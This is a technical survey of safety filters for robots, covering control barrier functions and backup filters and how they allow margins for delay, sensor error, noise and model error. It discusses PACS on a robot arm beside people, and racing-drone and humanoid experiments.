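Singletary and colleagues account for delay by predicting the state the robot will be in when a new command begins to act. Suppose commands take 60 ms to act and the filter runs every 20 ms, so three earlier commands are still pending. The filter stores these commands, simulates the robot's motion under them, and applies the barrier condition to the final simulated state. The condition remains linear in the new command, and the only additional computation is the short simulation.

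The proof assumes an accurate model and a known delay equal to a whole number of control periods. The robot must also start from a state where it stays safe until its first command arrives. Because of the delay, nothing the filter decides now can change what happens over the next 60 ms. If a gust hits the robot in that time, the filter's prediction is wrong.

A version of the theorem covers prediction error by allowing the true state to differ from the predicted one by a bounded amount and checking the condition for every state within that bound. The buffer then only has to cover the prediction error. The braking robot travels 12 cm in 60 ms, so if the prediction gets its average speed right to within 5%, the buffer needs to be only 6 mm. Singletary and colleagues note that a system's input delay is usually easy to identify, which makes prediction a good choice for constant delays. A delay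 that varies unpredictably by 10 ms adds another 2 cm to the buffer.

Both corrections were tested on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled robot that falls over unless it keeps balancing. It had to stay within half a metre of a fixed point while a Kalman filter estimated its state from noisy sensors. The ordinary backup filter kept it there at 40 Hz but failed at 20 Hz and with an input delay of 30 ms, just over one period of a 40 Hz controller. The corrected filter kept the robot in bounds. This is a useful warning about unstable robots, which tolerate much less delay than robots that can simply stop, but the simulator was close to the model the filter used for prediction.

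Prediction also helps with old measurements. If a LiDAR scan shows a fixed wall as it was 100 ms ago, the robot can use a record of its motion since then to calculate the wall's current position relative to itself. The 20 cm in the table therefore applies to a filter that makes no such correction. The filter has no record of a moving obstacle's commands, so it has to assume a maximum speed. A person who might walk at 1.6 m/s in any direction could be 16 cm from where the scan showed them. Filters for arms that work beside people build such bounds into reachable sets.

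### How long perception takes

Filters that work from camera images spend most of their time on perception. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains a filter that takes its safety rule as a sentence, such as "avoid the wine bottle". A large vision-language network turns the images and the sentence into a list of numbers. One small network then rates the proposed command, and another outputs a safer one. On a data-centre graphics processor, the large network takes about 42 ms and the small ones less than 0.5 ms each. This filter, too, takes under a millisecond only if the large network's time is excluded.

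The simulated robot arm works at 20 Hz, so the filter has 50 ms per decision. Executing the safer command directly takes about 43 ms, just within this limit. But in their main experiments, Tabbara and colleagues used a version that generates many candidate commands and picks the safe one closest to the original, which takes about 220 ms, more than four times the limit. This delay did not affect the results because the simulator pauses until the filter finishes, but a physical arm would keep moving. The faster version had similar safety results on most tasks, but it completed a three-block stacking task in 33% of runs, compared with 52% for the slower one.

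The same three researchers report a similar problem in *CrossSafe* (2026), which trains one filter for several two-armed robots. Its vision and robot-state encoders take 59.8 ms on an NVIDIA A40, and the full decision takes 73.0 ms, while the simulated robots receive a command every 40 ms. At 2 m/s, a robot would travel about 15 cm in 73 ms. A faster processor would reduce this distance, but speeding up the rest of the computation would help little unless the encoders became far faster.

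Neither filter offers a formal guarantee. CrossSafe reduced collisions from 64.1% of episodes to 39.8% on robots it had trained on. The two papers are evidence of how slow modern perception is, and a filter with a formal guarantee would face the same delay if it got obstacle positions from a network of this size.

### Errors in the measured state

A measurement can be recent and still wrong. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, by Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), covers the case in which the filter sees only an estimate x̂ of the state x, and the distance between the two is at most E. The filter evaluates the barrier condition at the estimate and demands a surplus:

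$$\nabla h(\hat x)\cdot\big(f(\hat x)+g(\hat x)u\big)+\alpha(h(\hat x))\ \ge\ E\,\big(L_1+L_2\|u\|\big).$$

The constants L₁ and L₂ limit how much the left side can change per unit of error in the state. L₁ covers the terms that do not involve the command, and L₂ covers the effect of the command. If the inequality holds at the estimated state, the ordinary condition holds at any true state within distance E of that estimate.

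The surplus grows with the size of the command, because a command's effect depends on the robot's state, which the filter has only a rough estimate of. A robot may therefore be unable to compensate for a bad estimate by acting more forcefully. The term ‖u‖ also turns the QP into a second-order cone program, which is somewhat harder to solve but can still be solved efficiently.

For the braking robot, the designer can handle an error in distance alone by simply subtracting 3 cm from h. Speed errors require a larger margin. If the robot reads 2.0 m/s when its true speed is 2.1 m/s, it needs another 5 cm to stop, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed.

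The same inequality can be used to specify how accurate perception must be in each state. Dean and colleagues do this by solving it for the largest error at which some permitted command still exists. Under their model of learning error, accuracy near a state improves with the number of training images from similar states, so the designer should collect the most images where the tolerated error is smallest.

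They also tested a simulated Segway, which must keep its pitch angle within limits. When they shifted the pitch measurement by a constant 0.2 (presumably radians, so about 11 degrees), the corrected filter kept the robot in the safe set but an ordinary barrier filter did not. The result was the same when they estimated position and pitch with a model trained on 800 images from a virtual camera.

The camera test shows how hard it is to be sure of a bound. The filter assumed a maximum error of 0.2, but the error reached 0.201 during the successful run. The robot stayed safe, but strictly speaking the theorem did not apply to that run. The researchers also estimated L₁ and L₂ by sampling a grid of states, which can miss the steepest point. Finally, the theory assumes that a single measurement determines the whole state, but a single camera image does not show how fast a robot is moving.

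### Noise and chattering commands

A fixed bound treats sensor error as a constant offset, but real sensor errors also fluctuate. These fluctuations cause problems for barrier conditions because the conditions depend on rates of change.

A 1 mm vibration at 50 Hz in a distance reading produces errors of about 0.3 m/s in the speed and 100 m/s² in the acceleration computed from it. Each differentiation multiplies a sine wave's amplitude by its angular frequency, which here is about 314 per second. Malik (2026), in *The Space-Time Transform*, proves a general version of this for barrier conditions, including higher-order ones. For any actuator limit, some bounded noise signal will make the condition require more than the actuator can deliver.

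Suppose the braking robot has no wheel sensors and calculates its speed from the difference between two range readings taken 20 ms apart. If each reading can be off by 3 cm, the difference can be off by 6 cm and the speed by 3 m/s, which is more than the robot's true speed. The filter may calculate at one check that the robot is moving fast toward the wall and command full braking, then calculate at the next that it is backing away and needs no correction. This chatter wears out motors and shakes the robot, which can make the next measurements worse. When a noisy reading makes the condition require more braking than the robot has, the QP has no solution.

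Smoothing the sensor readings to reduce noise adds delay because it averages in old data. At 2 m/s, the output of a simple smoothing filter with a 50 ms time constant lags about 10 cm behind the true distance. Malik proves that with such smoothing, the robot can reach the boundary of the safe set while the smoothed margin is still positive, so the safety filter does not yet require full braking.

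Malik's alternative builds the smoothing into the safety condition, so the lag can be included in the proof. Nobody has tried it on a robot, but in simulations of a third-order system it was safe in every run and reduced the total variation of the command (the sum of all its ups and downs) by more than 99% compared with a conventional barrier method.

The argument is strongest for robots that calculate velocity or acceleration by differentiating position measurements. A robot that measures its speed directly, with wheel encoders or a gyroscope, avoids at least one differentiation. A state estimator that combines several sensors using a motion model can also smooth with less lag than a plain average, but it depends on the model being right.

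### When the model is wrong

Model error is anything that makes the robot move differently from the equations, such as weak brakes, an unexpected load or wind. The most direct correction is to treat it as a bounded disturbance and subtract its worst possible effect on h. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2023) does this and also corrects for sampling and estimation. Its condition subtracts one term for the worst disturbance and another that grows with the possible distance between the true state and the last sampled estimate.

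In the braking robot, brakes that are 10% weak act like a push of up to 0.4 m/s² toward the wall. With α(h) = h, the correction lowers the earlier limit on acceleration, a(h/v − 1), by 0.4 m/s². This works well far from the wall, but when the margin h is zero, the corrected condition requires braking at 4.4 m/s², and the robot can brake at only 4 m/s². At 2 m/s, the filter has no permitted command anywhere in the last 20 cm of margin. The designer has to recalculate h for brakes of 3.6 m/s², which adds the 5.6 cm in the table. In general, besides subtracting a term from the condition, the designer has to find a smaller set that the robot can stay inside despite the disturbance.

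Input-to-state safety allows a disturbance to push the robot out of the safe set, but provably limits how far. Kolathaya and Ames illustrate the idea with a one-variable system, ẋ = −x + x²u, that must keep x at or below 2. Without disturbances, the command u = 0 is provably safe because x shrinks by itself. But if a constant disturbance of 1 is added to the command when x = 2, x grows without limit. With the command u = −x² instead, x provably stays at or below 2 + δ²/4 for a disturbance of size δ, which is 2.25 for a disturbance of 1.

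In a filter, the correction becomes an extra term in the barrier condition:

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)+\alpha(h(x))\ \ge\ \frac{\|\nabla h(x)\cdot g(x)\|^2}{\epsilon}.$$

The sensitivity of the margin h to the command is s = ‖∇h·g‖. A disturbance of size δ that acts through the same actuators can reduce the rate of change of h by at most sδ. The extra term contributes s²/ε, and s²/ε − sδ is at least −εδ²/4 for any s. If α(h) = h, the margin therefore never falls below −εδ²/4. A smaller ε keeps the robot closer to the original set but requires stronger corrections.

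This condition does not contain δ, so the designer can apply it without knowing the disturbance in advance, but still needs some bound on δ to decide how far inside the real obstacle boundary to place the set. Provided the actuators can still deliver the required commands, a disturbance twice as large as expected weakens the guarantee but does not void it, because the robot goes at most four times as far outside the set. The guarantee covers only disturbances that act like an error in the command, which excludes a side wind on a robot that can only drive forward and backward.

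### Learning the dynamics from data

The methods above need a reasonable model to start from. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) learn the model while the robot operates, using a Gaussian process. This statistical method fits a curve to data and gives a prediction and a variance at every point. The variance is small near past observations and large far from them.

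Their filter is a form of model predictive shielding that checks regions instead of a single simulated path. The Gaussian process gives a region that should contain the next state with a chosen probability, and the filter carries this region forward through each step of the recovery. Every region must avoid the obstacles, and the robot must return to a known invariant set within a fixed number of steps. The filter calculates the regions with formulas, so it need not simulate thousands of random futures.

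The guarantee is probabilistic. Each decision has a small permitted risk, and the theorem bounds the probability of any violation by the sum of these risks. If every decision may fail with probability 1 in 10,000, a robot that makes 50 decisions a second reaches a sum of 1 after 200 seconds, and the bound is then useless. To keep the bound below 1% for an hour, each decision may carry a risk of only about 1 in 18 million. The true risk may be far lower than the sum because most decisions happen nowhere near an obstacle, but the theorem doesn't take that into account.

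The method also requires prior knowledge. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that the designer supplies a linear backup policy and a set that the policy keeps invariant under every disturbance, and that the robot starts inside that set. They also assume smooth dynamics, bounded disturbances and sensor noise of known variance. The guarantee applies only once the Gaussian process has been calibrated well enough for its uncertainty estimates to be reliable. This calibration matters especially for very small probabilities. An estimate of a 1-in-18-million event depends on the assumed shape of the error distribution, because no practical test run contains enough data to check it. A wet floor or a worn tyre can also make past data misleading without increasing the model's predicted variance.

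The reported results show strong performance and no safety violations in simulated control tasks. This is good evidence that the shield works when the assumptions hold, but a test of ordinary length can't distinguish a risk of 1 in 18 million from one of 1 in a million.

### The price of the margins

Every correction removes states that the robot could otherwise use. In the braking example, a robot half a metre from the wall may travel at 2 m/s if it has perfect information, but at only about 1.5 m/s with all the errors in the table. The filter also starts intervening earlier on every approach, so the policy has less control over the robot and will finish its task more slowly, or not at all.

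Whether the margin is fixed or varies with speed matters as well as its size. A fixed buffer of 20 cm around every obstacle leaves only 40 cm of an 80 cm doorway, which is too narrow for a robot 50 cm wide. But 20 cm is the distance the robot travels during the delay at 2 m/s. At 0.2 m/s it travels only 2 cm, so a buffer that depends on speed lets the robot pass through the doorway slowly.

A more serious problem arises when the margins leave no permitted command. Li, Chen and Dimarogonas (2026) study this for the condition with ε in *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints*. One of their examples resembles a robot approaching a wall, with a disturbance of up to 3 and commands limited to 15. The smallest ε they try makes the filter extremely robust on paper, but it adds a correction of about 55 at the edge of the safe set, more than three times what the actuator can deliver.

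They derive an exact test for whether a permitted command exists. For each state, they calculate the strongest response the actuators can produce and use it to find the smallest ε that allows such a command. If the actuators cannot satisfy even the ordinary barrier condition, no choice of ε helps. They also give a procedure for choosing ε in advance so that it passes the test over the whole safe set, and they try it on a simulated cruise-control system.

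The braking robot fails this test if h assumes full braking at 4 m/s², because at the edge of the set the robot needs all its braking to stay in and has none left to counter a disturbance. If the designer instead calculates h for 3 m/s² and keeps the last 1 m/s² in reserve, ε = 0.7 passes at speeds up to 2 m/s, and a disturbance of 0.4 m/s² can push h at most 2.8 cm below zero. The planned stopping distance at 2 m/s rises from 0.50 m to 0.67 m. If the designer knew for certain that the brakes were never more than 10% weak, 0.56 m would be enough, so not knowing the disturbance adds about 11 cm, plus the 2.8 cm by which h can fall below zero.

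If the robot still reaches a state where the filter permits no command, the filter needs a fallback rule. A common one, which Dean and colleagues describe, is to add a slack variable to the optimisation. This lets the solver violate the safety condition, but adds a large penalty to the objective when it does. The robot always receives a command, and if the slack stays small, the violation usually does too. But the original guarantee no longer holds, so an experimenter who uses slack should record how often it was nonzero and how large it became.

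Backup filters have a better option when their robust condition fails, because they can execute the backup policy. This keeps the robot safe as long as the model and the error bounds are right. Singletary and colleagues note that the condition can fail near the edge of the set even though the robot is still inside it, because the condition covers states that the robot could reach but won't.

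## PACS: safety checks every millisecond on a robot arm beside people

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) shows that a safety filter can include margins for delay and sensor error and still let a robot arm finish its task beside a person. The filter, called PACS (path-consistent safety filtering), slows or stops the arm along the path it was already following. PACS checks the motion 1,000 times a second, and each check takes 0.20 ms on average. The tests used a Franka arm that sorted blocks next to a person and took blocks from a person's hand. The policies in these tests learned by imitating human demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, but the safety proof holds for either kind.

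### From a chunk of actions to a trajectory

The policies are diffusion policies, neural networks that refine random noise into a sequence of actions like those in the demonstrations. Each real task had 50 demonstrations. The network receives two camera images and the joint angles, and outputs a chunk of 16 or 50 small joint movements, depending on the policy. The arm executes the first six movements in about 0.2 s, and then the network produces a new chunk.

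PACS adds these movements up into a series of waypoints. It then computes the fastest trajectory through them that stays within the limits on the joints' speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Earlier filters of this kind accepted only one goal position at a time and planned to stop there, so with a chunk of actions they must either stop at every waypoint or skip some.

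The filter changes the arm's speed along this trajectory but never its path. A CBF filter often pushes the arm away from an approaching hand. This can move the arm to positions that no demonstration covered, where an imitation policy is unreliable. The policies on the real arm also receive no speed measurements, so slowing down does not by itself give them unfamiliar input.

However, the filter can't steer the arm around obstacles. If someone leaves a box on the path, the arm stops in front of it and stays there until the policy happens to output another route. Römer and colleagues therefore recommend PACS for moving obstacles, which usually get out of the way.

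### Why the arm always has a safe stop

Every millisecond, the filter plans the next step of the intended trajectory followed by full braking along the same path. It computes everywhere the arm could be during this motion and everywhere the person could be until the arm is at rest. If the two regions stay apart, or any possible contact is gentle enough, the arm executes the step and the filter stores the braking motion. Otherwise, the arm follows the braking motion from the last successful check. It can speed up again as soon as a new check succeeds.

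The safety proof works by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe, and if it has a verified braking motion at one step, it also has one at the next. If the new candidate passes the check, the arm executes one verified step and has a new verified braking motion from the end of it. If the candidate fails, the arm continues with the old braking motion, which is still valid because the earlier check covered everything the person could do until the arm came to rest. This is the logic of model predictive shielding, applied to reachable sets.

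Römer and colleagues take the proof from *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) by Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, who developed the underlying filter, SARA shield. In both papers, a person may still bump into an arm that has stopped.

### What the reachable sets allow for

The proof holds only if the sets of possible positions include every position the arm and the person could reach. For the arm, PACS assumes a bound on the tracking error, the difference between the commanded trajectory and the one the arm follows. For the person, it assumes bounds on the errors in measured position and velocity, on the sensor delay, and on how fast a body part can move and accelerate.

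Römer and colleagues don't list the values they used, but a rough calculation shows which bounds matter most. Leaving out the acceleration limit, by the time the arm has stopped, a hand could be anywhere within a distance

$$r=\delta+v_{\max}\,(t_{\text{delay}}+t_{\text{step}}+t_{\text{brake}})$$

of its last measured position, where δ is the position error. Suppose the arm brakes within the acceleration and jerk limits that Römer and colleagues set for its normal motion. A joint turning at 2 rad/s, their highest speed limit, then needs 0.225 s to stop. Thumm and colleagues assume that no body part approaches the robot faster than 1.6 m/s, and at that speed a hand covers 36 cm while the arm brakes. A sensor delay of 20 ms would add 3.2 cm, and a position error of 1 cm would add another centimetre. The millisecond between checks adds 1.6 mm. Checking 100 times a second instead of 1,000 would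 cost about 1.4 cm, so this arm would gain far more from stronger braking or a lower top speed than from a faster filter.

If one of the bounds is wrong, the real hand or arm may be outside its computed set, and the proof no longer applies. The 1.6 m/s limit is a plausible weak point. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, note that the international standard for placing safety equipment uses 1.6 m/s for a walking person but 2 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. In 0.225 s, a hand moving at 2 m/s travels 9 cm farther than the 1.6 m/s limit allows for.

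This need not end in a collision. The filter measures the hand again a millisecond later and starts braking as soon as a check fails, so the arm would probably have slowed down before an unexpectedly fast hand touched it. But the theorem puts no limit on how hard that contact could be. If a sensor stops detecting the hand, the filter has no measurement to build a set around, so the designer has to add a rule for this case, such as stopping the arm.

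### No contact, or gentle contact

PACS can enforce either of two constraints from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. Speed and separation monitoring forbids contact while the arm is moving, so the arm must be at rest by the time the person could touch it. Power and force limiting permits contact if the arm's kinetic energy is too low to cause pain or injury. A single condition covers both, and it must hold at every moment of the candidate motion:

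$$C_{\text{person}}(t)\cap C_{\text{robot}}(t)=\varnothing\quad\text{or}\quad T_{\text{robot}}(t)\le T_{\text{safe}}(t).$$

Each C is the region that the person or the arm could occupy at time t, and T_robot is the arm's kinetic energy. Under speed and separation monitoring, T_safe is zero.

Under power and force limiting, the energy limit T_safe depends on the body part, the shape of the robot part that touches it, and whether the arm could clamp the body part against something. For a hand, PACS allows 0.265 J if the hand is free to move away and 0.014 J if it could be clamped. For a fork near a face, it allows 0.001 J, a limit chosen for the eye. If the arm's effective mass at contact is 4 kg, these limits correspond to speeds of about 36, 8 and 2 cm/s.

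Because the limit for a free hand is so much higher, it is useful to identify when clamping is impossible. SARA shield rules out clamping if the hand can't reach the table in time, if the gap between the robot arm and the table is wider than the hand, or if the whole arm segment is moving away from the table. Thumm and colleagues replayed recorded motions of six people doing tasks such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and measured how much of its normal trajectory a simulated arm completed. The arm completed 93% with SARA shield, 82% when the filter treated every contact as possible clamping, and 59% when the filter allowed no contact while the arm was moving. It completed only 7% when it stopped whenever anyone came within 1.17 m of its base.

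The researchers also tested the energy limits on a physical Schunk arm. The arm pressed tools of four shapes against a certified force gauge that imitated five body parts, and no measurement exceeded its limit. In a second test, the arm struck a pendulum of varying mass, and the pendulum never received more energy than the filter allowed. But the researchers typed in the position of the imitated body part for the force measurements, so those measurements don't show how well the system tracks a real person.

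The energy rule also assumes that people don't add to the impact by moving into the arm, so the guarantee doesn't cover someone who swings a hand into a slow arm. The rule covers only the first impact. An arm that stops while pressing a hand against a table keeps pressing it, so Thumm and colleagues added a separate reaction, triggered by a force sensor, that responds within 100 ms.

Engineers can also use the thresholds to check a robot that has no such filter. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a learned factory robot that slows to 70% of its normal speed near people. At that speed, its peak energy was 0.295 J, below SARA shield's 0.49 J limit for blunt contact with a hand. To meet the 0.11 J limit for a face, the robot would have to slow to about 43% of its normal speed.

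These rules were not written for the feeding task. ISO (2016) restricts the specification to industrial robots, although it adds that the principles may be useful elsewhere. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the formulas for separation distance are now in an annex of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the main standard for industrial robot systems. ISO (2025) states that this standard does not cover access by the public or non-working adults, which would presumably rule out feeding patients at home.

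### Task success in simulation

Römer and colleagues first tested PACS on three standard simulated tasks (lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg) while a ball moved across the table as an obstacle. They ran each method 100 times per task.

| Method | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, direct control of the gripper's position | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
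| No filter, PACS trajectories | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| CBF filter | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| PACS, no contact while moving | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| PACS, contact below an energy limit | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

With the same trajectories, the success rate was 0.70 without the filter and 0.69 or 0.72 with it. These differences are small enough to be chance, so the braking itself reduced success little or not at all. The rest of the system did reduce it. An unfiltered controller that moved the gripper directly had a success rate of 0.91, and Römer and colleagues attribute the drop to small errors in converting gripper positions into joint angles. Adding PACS to a policy that outputs gripper positions could therefore lower its success rate even if the filter never intervened.

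Planning from whole chunks of actions helped a lot. A version of PACS that handled one action at a time averaged 0.41 and 0.44 under the two constraints.

The CBF filter's 0.04 is a poor result for this combination of filter and policy, but it doesn't show that barrier filters generally work badly with learned policies, because this policy was trained without the filter. The PS2-RL quadrotor flew more accurately when its policy was trained with its filter, and an imitation policy might also improve if its demonstrations included the filter's corrections.

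### Three tasks on a real arm

Römer and colleagues ran each combination of task, policy and filter setting 30 times on the physical Franka FR3. They also tested SmolVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into actions, but only on the handover task, because it performed poorly on the other two.

| Task and policy | Success without filter | Success with PACS | Time in violation without filter | Time in violation with PACS |
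|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 0.77 | 0.80 | 67% | 0% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 1.00 | 0.97 | 32% | 0% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 0.77 | 0.80 | 41% | 0% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 0.63 | 0.63 | 85% | 0% |

In the sorting task, the arm put red blocks into a box while a person took the green ones, moving in different patterns and at different speeds. No contact was allowed. In the handover task, the arm took a block from a moving hand. The feeding results come from tests on a printed face with a hole for a mouth. Römer and colleagues also tried feeding a real person, but they present this as a video demonstration and give no success rate.

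A violation here means that the arm had too much energy at a moment when contact was possible according to the reachable sets, whether or not it hit anyone. The unfiltered policies were in this state 56% of the time on average, and every unfiltered run included at least one violation. Violations are counted using the same kind of sets as the filter uses, so a tracking error that caused the filter to allow a violation could also keep it from being counted. Römer and colleagues report no independent measurement of distances or contact forces in these trials.

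The sample is also small. If a task had no violations in 30 runs, its true violation rate could still be almost 10% per run (at 95% confidence). Pooling all 120 filtered runs lowers that limit to 2.5%. The trials are good evidence that a filter with realistic margins lets an arm finish its work next to a person, but the case for the filter's safety still depends mainly on the proof and its bounds.

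The CBF filter succeeded in 43% of runs on the sorting task, compared with 80% for PACS. The recorded paths show that the filter pushed the arm into areas the demonstrations had not covered. When the policy did recover, it usually needed a few seconds.

A CBF check took 0.64 ms on average, compared with 0.20 ms for PACS. Both averages fit within the 1 ms between checks, but PACS leaves more time for slow cases. Römer and colleagues give no maximum for either. Recomputing the trajectory takes about 5 ms, but PACS does this only once per chunk. A late check is less dangerous with PACS than with a filter that must compute a new command every time, because a verified braking motion is already in memory. If the motor controller switches to that motion automatically, a missed deadline causes a brief slowdown.

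Another hardware test, with nobody in the workspace, compared the PACS trajectories with the usual method of sending the policy's actions straight to the arm. Both succeeded in 93% of runs, and PACS cut the average time from 25.2 to 21.7 s. This shows the trajectory planner is efficient, but a person nearby would slow the arm down. The sorting runs with a person took 32.6 s on average, though the block positions also varied in those runs.

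### The same shield with reinforcement learning

The induction argument doesn't depend on how the policy was trained. The filter adds a stop to each proposed trajectory and checks the result in the same way, whether the trajectory came from an imitation policy, a reinforcement-learning policy or a random number generator. A bad policy makes the arm stop more often and fail more tasks, but the arm still executes only verified motions.

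The Munich group had already used the argument with reinforcement learning. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) trained a simulated six-joint arm to reach goal positions at a table where a person was working. The policy chose a new intermediate goal every 200 ms. Their shield checked the motion every 4 ms, and each check took 0.5 ms. It required the arm to be at rest before the person could reach it. The person's movements came from motion-capture recordings, and the shield assumed that the person moved no faster than 2 m/s.

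With random goals, an unshielded policy collided with the person in about 20% of episodes. The shielded policy had no such collisions. By the end of training, both policies reached the goal in about 65% of episodes. In about 10% of the shielded episodes, the recorded person walked into the stationary arm. The other 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person blocked the way.

In a second experiment, where the person stood on the shortest path to the goal, the shield helped the policy learn as well as keeping the person safe. The shielded policy learned to go around the person, but the unshielded policy never did and was still colliding in about a quarter of episodes late in training. A likely reason is that a collision ended the episode, so the unshielded policy rarely got far enough to discover the longer route.

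This work was done entirely in simulation, and its proof assumed that the arm follows its trajectory exactly. The 2024 and 2025 papers replaced that assumption with an error bound and tested on real arms, but the 2024 paper used a fixed pick-and-place motion and the 2025 paper used imitation policies. None of the three runs a policy trained by reinforcement learning on a physical arm. The safety proof would still apply to such a policy, but the good task success might not carry over. Task success depends on the policy still working when the filter slows the arm, and a reinforcement-learning policy that uses joint speeds as input may not do so unless it was trained with the filter.

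### Robots that can't simply stop

Brakes can keep an arm bolted to a table at rest without any computation, but a walking humanoid that loses power falls over. Conventional machine safety assumes that switching a machine off makes it safe, whereas a humanoid has to keep balancing to stay safe. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the "fail-passive gap." In their view, research on separation monitoring and force limiting applies to humanoids only until the safety system triggers a stop.

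Ding and colleagues built a work cell in which a light curtain detects people and sends a stop command over a wireless link to a Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot needed 0.3 to 1.0 s to come to a balanced standstill. If it has one foot in the air, it must finish the step first, and braking too hard can make it fall. When they deliberately cut the link, the robot stopped without falling in all 12 trials, within 0.5 to 1.3 s. They put the worst case for the whole chain, from the light curtain to standstill, at about 1.1 s. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers almost 1.8 m in that time, about five times as far as the hand travels while the arm brakes.

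An induction proof for a humanoid would require knowing which states the robot can stop from. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a network to estimate this from simulated emergency stops. On five new motion recordings from a real G1, the network correctly identified 94% of the states from which a simulated stop failed and 70% of those from which it succeeded. That makes it a useful warning system, but it cannot provide the verified stop that the proof needs at every step. In a separate simulation test, more floor friction than in training made the robot trip as it braked, and the share of dangerous states the network identified fell from 89% to 75%.

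Braking along the path doesn't work for every flying robot either. A quadcopter at the top of a loop is upside down and can't stop there. It has to roll upright and climb or drop into a hover, so its fallback must be a full recovery manoeuvre like the one in PS2-RL. The induction argument still works if the manoeuvre ends in a state the robot can hold. But hovering takes power, a working controller and a good state estimate, so the error bounds must hold until the drone lands. The arm's tracking bound has to hold only until its brakes engage.

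## Backup filters on hardware: a racing drone and a walking robot

Two experiments have tested backup filters like PS2-RL's on physical robots. On a racing drone flown by a human pilot, the filter ran in 0.35 ms on a 10 g microcontroller and kept the drone inside an invisible box at speeds up to 104 km/h. On a four-legged robot, a learned policy with a backup filter reached its goal in 45 of 60 trials. The drone's task was easier because its boundary was a set of known coordinates, while the walking robot had to detect obstacles with a LiDAR.

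### A pilot in place of the policy

In *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022) put their filter between a pilot's radio and the drone's flight controller. The pilot wears video goggles and sends a throttle setting and three rotation rates. The filter adjusts these commands if necessary, and the flight controller drives the motors to match them. As with PACS, the safety proof holds for any source of commands, so the pilot can stand in for a learned policy. However, a pilot who notices the drone slowing down can turn away, while a policy trained without the filter might keep steering toward the boundary.

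The backup manoeuvre is a hand-tuned controller that slows the drone to 0.1 m/s or less. If the drone is near a wall of the box, the controller also moves it back inside. Without this addition, the drone could stop exactly at the boundary and stay stuck there, because the filter completely overrides the pilot's commands at that point.

At each check, the filter simulates this manoeuvre from the drone's current position, orientation, velocity and rotation rate, and finds the smallest margin h_I along the path. A backup CBF would then solve a QP, which according to Singletary and colleagues typically requires a desktop-class processor. Their filter blends the pilot's command with the backup command instead:

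$$u=\lambda\,u_{\text{pilot}}+(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{backup}},\qquad \lambda=1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{\beta\,h_I}{v_\perp}\right).$$

Here v⊥ is the drone's speed toward the boundary, and β is a constant the designer tunes. When βh_I/v⊥ is 3, the pilot's command has a weight of 95%. At 1 the weight is 63%, and at 0 the drone executes only the backup command. Dividing by the speed makes the filter intervene earlier on a fast approach while still letting a slow drone fly close to the boundary.

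The proof uses the fact that the drone must pass through a state where h_I is zero before it can leave the control-invariant set. In that state, the filter outputs only the backup command, which keeps the drone in the set. The filter needs no solver, so it can't fail because of an infeasible QP. Blending two commands within the actuator limits also gives a command within those limits.

Blending weakens the pilot's whole command, including the part parallel to the wall. A QP could instead remove only the motion toward the wall and let the drone race along it. The weakening matters little in a large box but would be a serious handicap on a racecourse with walls on both sides.

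Each call to the filter takes about 0.35 ms on the drone's Teensy 4.1 microcontroller. The filter runs 400 times a second, whenever the navigation unit delivers new data, so it uses about 14% of the time available. PS2-RL's filter took 0.62 ms on a data-centre graphics processor, for a quadrotor model with ten state variables, compared with 13 in the drone's model. The drone's filter can be faster on a far weaker computer because it skips the sensitivity calculations and the QP. At 104 km/h, the drone travels 1 cm while the filter computes and 7 cm between checks.

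### Delay and disturbances on the drone

A drone has to tilt before it can brake, so the main delay is the time it takes to start rotating. The simulated recovery includes this delay. In the model, the rotation rate ω follows the commanded rate according to

$$\dot\omega=C\,(\omega_{\text{des}}-\omega),$$

with C around 50 per second for a well-tuned racing drone. After a new command, the modelled drone reaches 63% of the requested rate in 20 ms and 95% in 60 ms. Singletary and colleagues use this one equation to cover the flight controller's response and the communication delay between the sensors and the controller. It is an approximation, because the modelled drone begins to rotate immediately, while a drone with a pure delay would do nothing at first. At 104 km/h, 20 ms corresponds to 58 cm.

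The drone researchers did less about disturbances. In their reply to the journal's reviewers, *Response to Reviews on Manuscript RA-L 21-2636*, they say the formal guarantee applies only to the simplified dynamics. They considered measuring the model error and adding a correction for it, but judged the error negligible for safety. They also left air drag out of the model because drag helps a fast drone slow down.

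This is reasonable in still air. But in a tailwind, drag pushes the drone toward the boundary once it is slower than the wind, which happens at the end of every braking manoeuvre. The backup controller partly corrects for this because it responds to the measured velocity, but the proof includes no bound on wind and no margin for errors in the position, which comes from GPS and motion sensors.

### What happened in flight

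In the fastest test, the pilot flew the drone toward a wall of the box, starting 40 m away from it. The drone reached 104 km/h, began braking 15 m from the wall and stopped 1.7 m short of it, although the pilot kept trying to fly past it. Stopping in that distance takes an average deceleration of about 31 m/s², more than three times gravity, and the drone tilted almost 90 degrees to achieve it.

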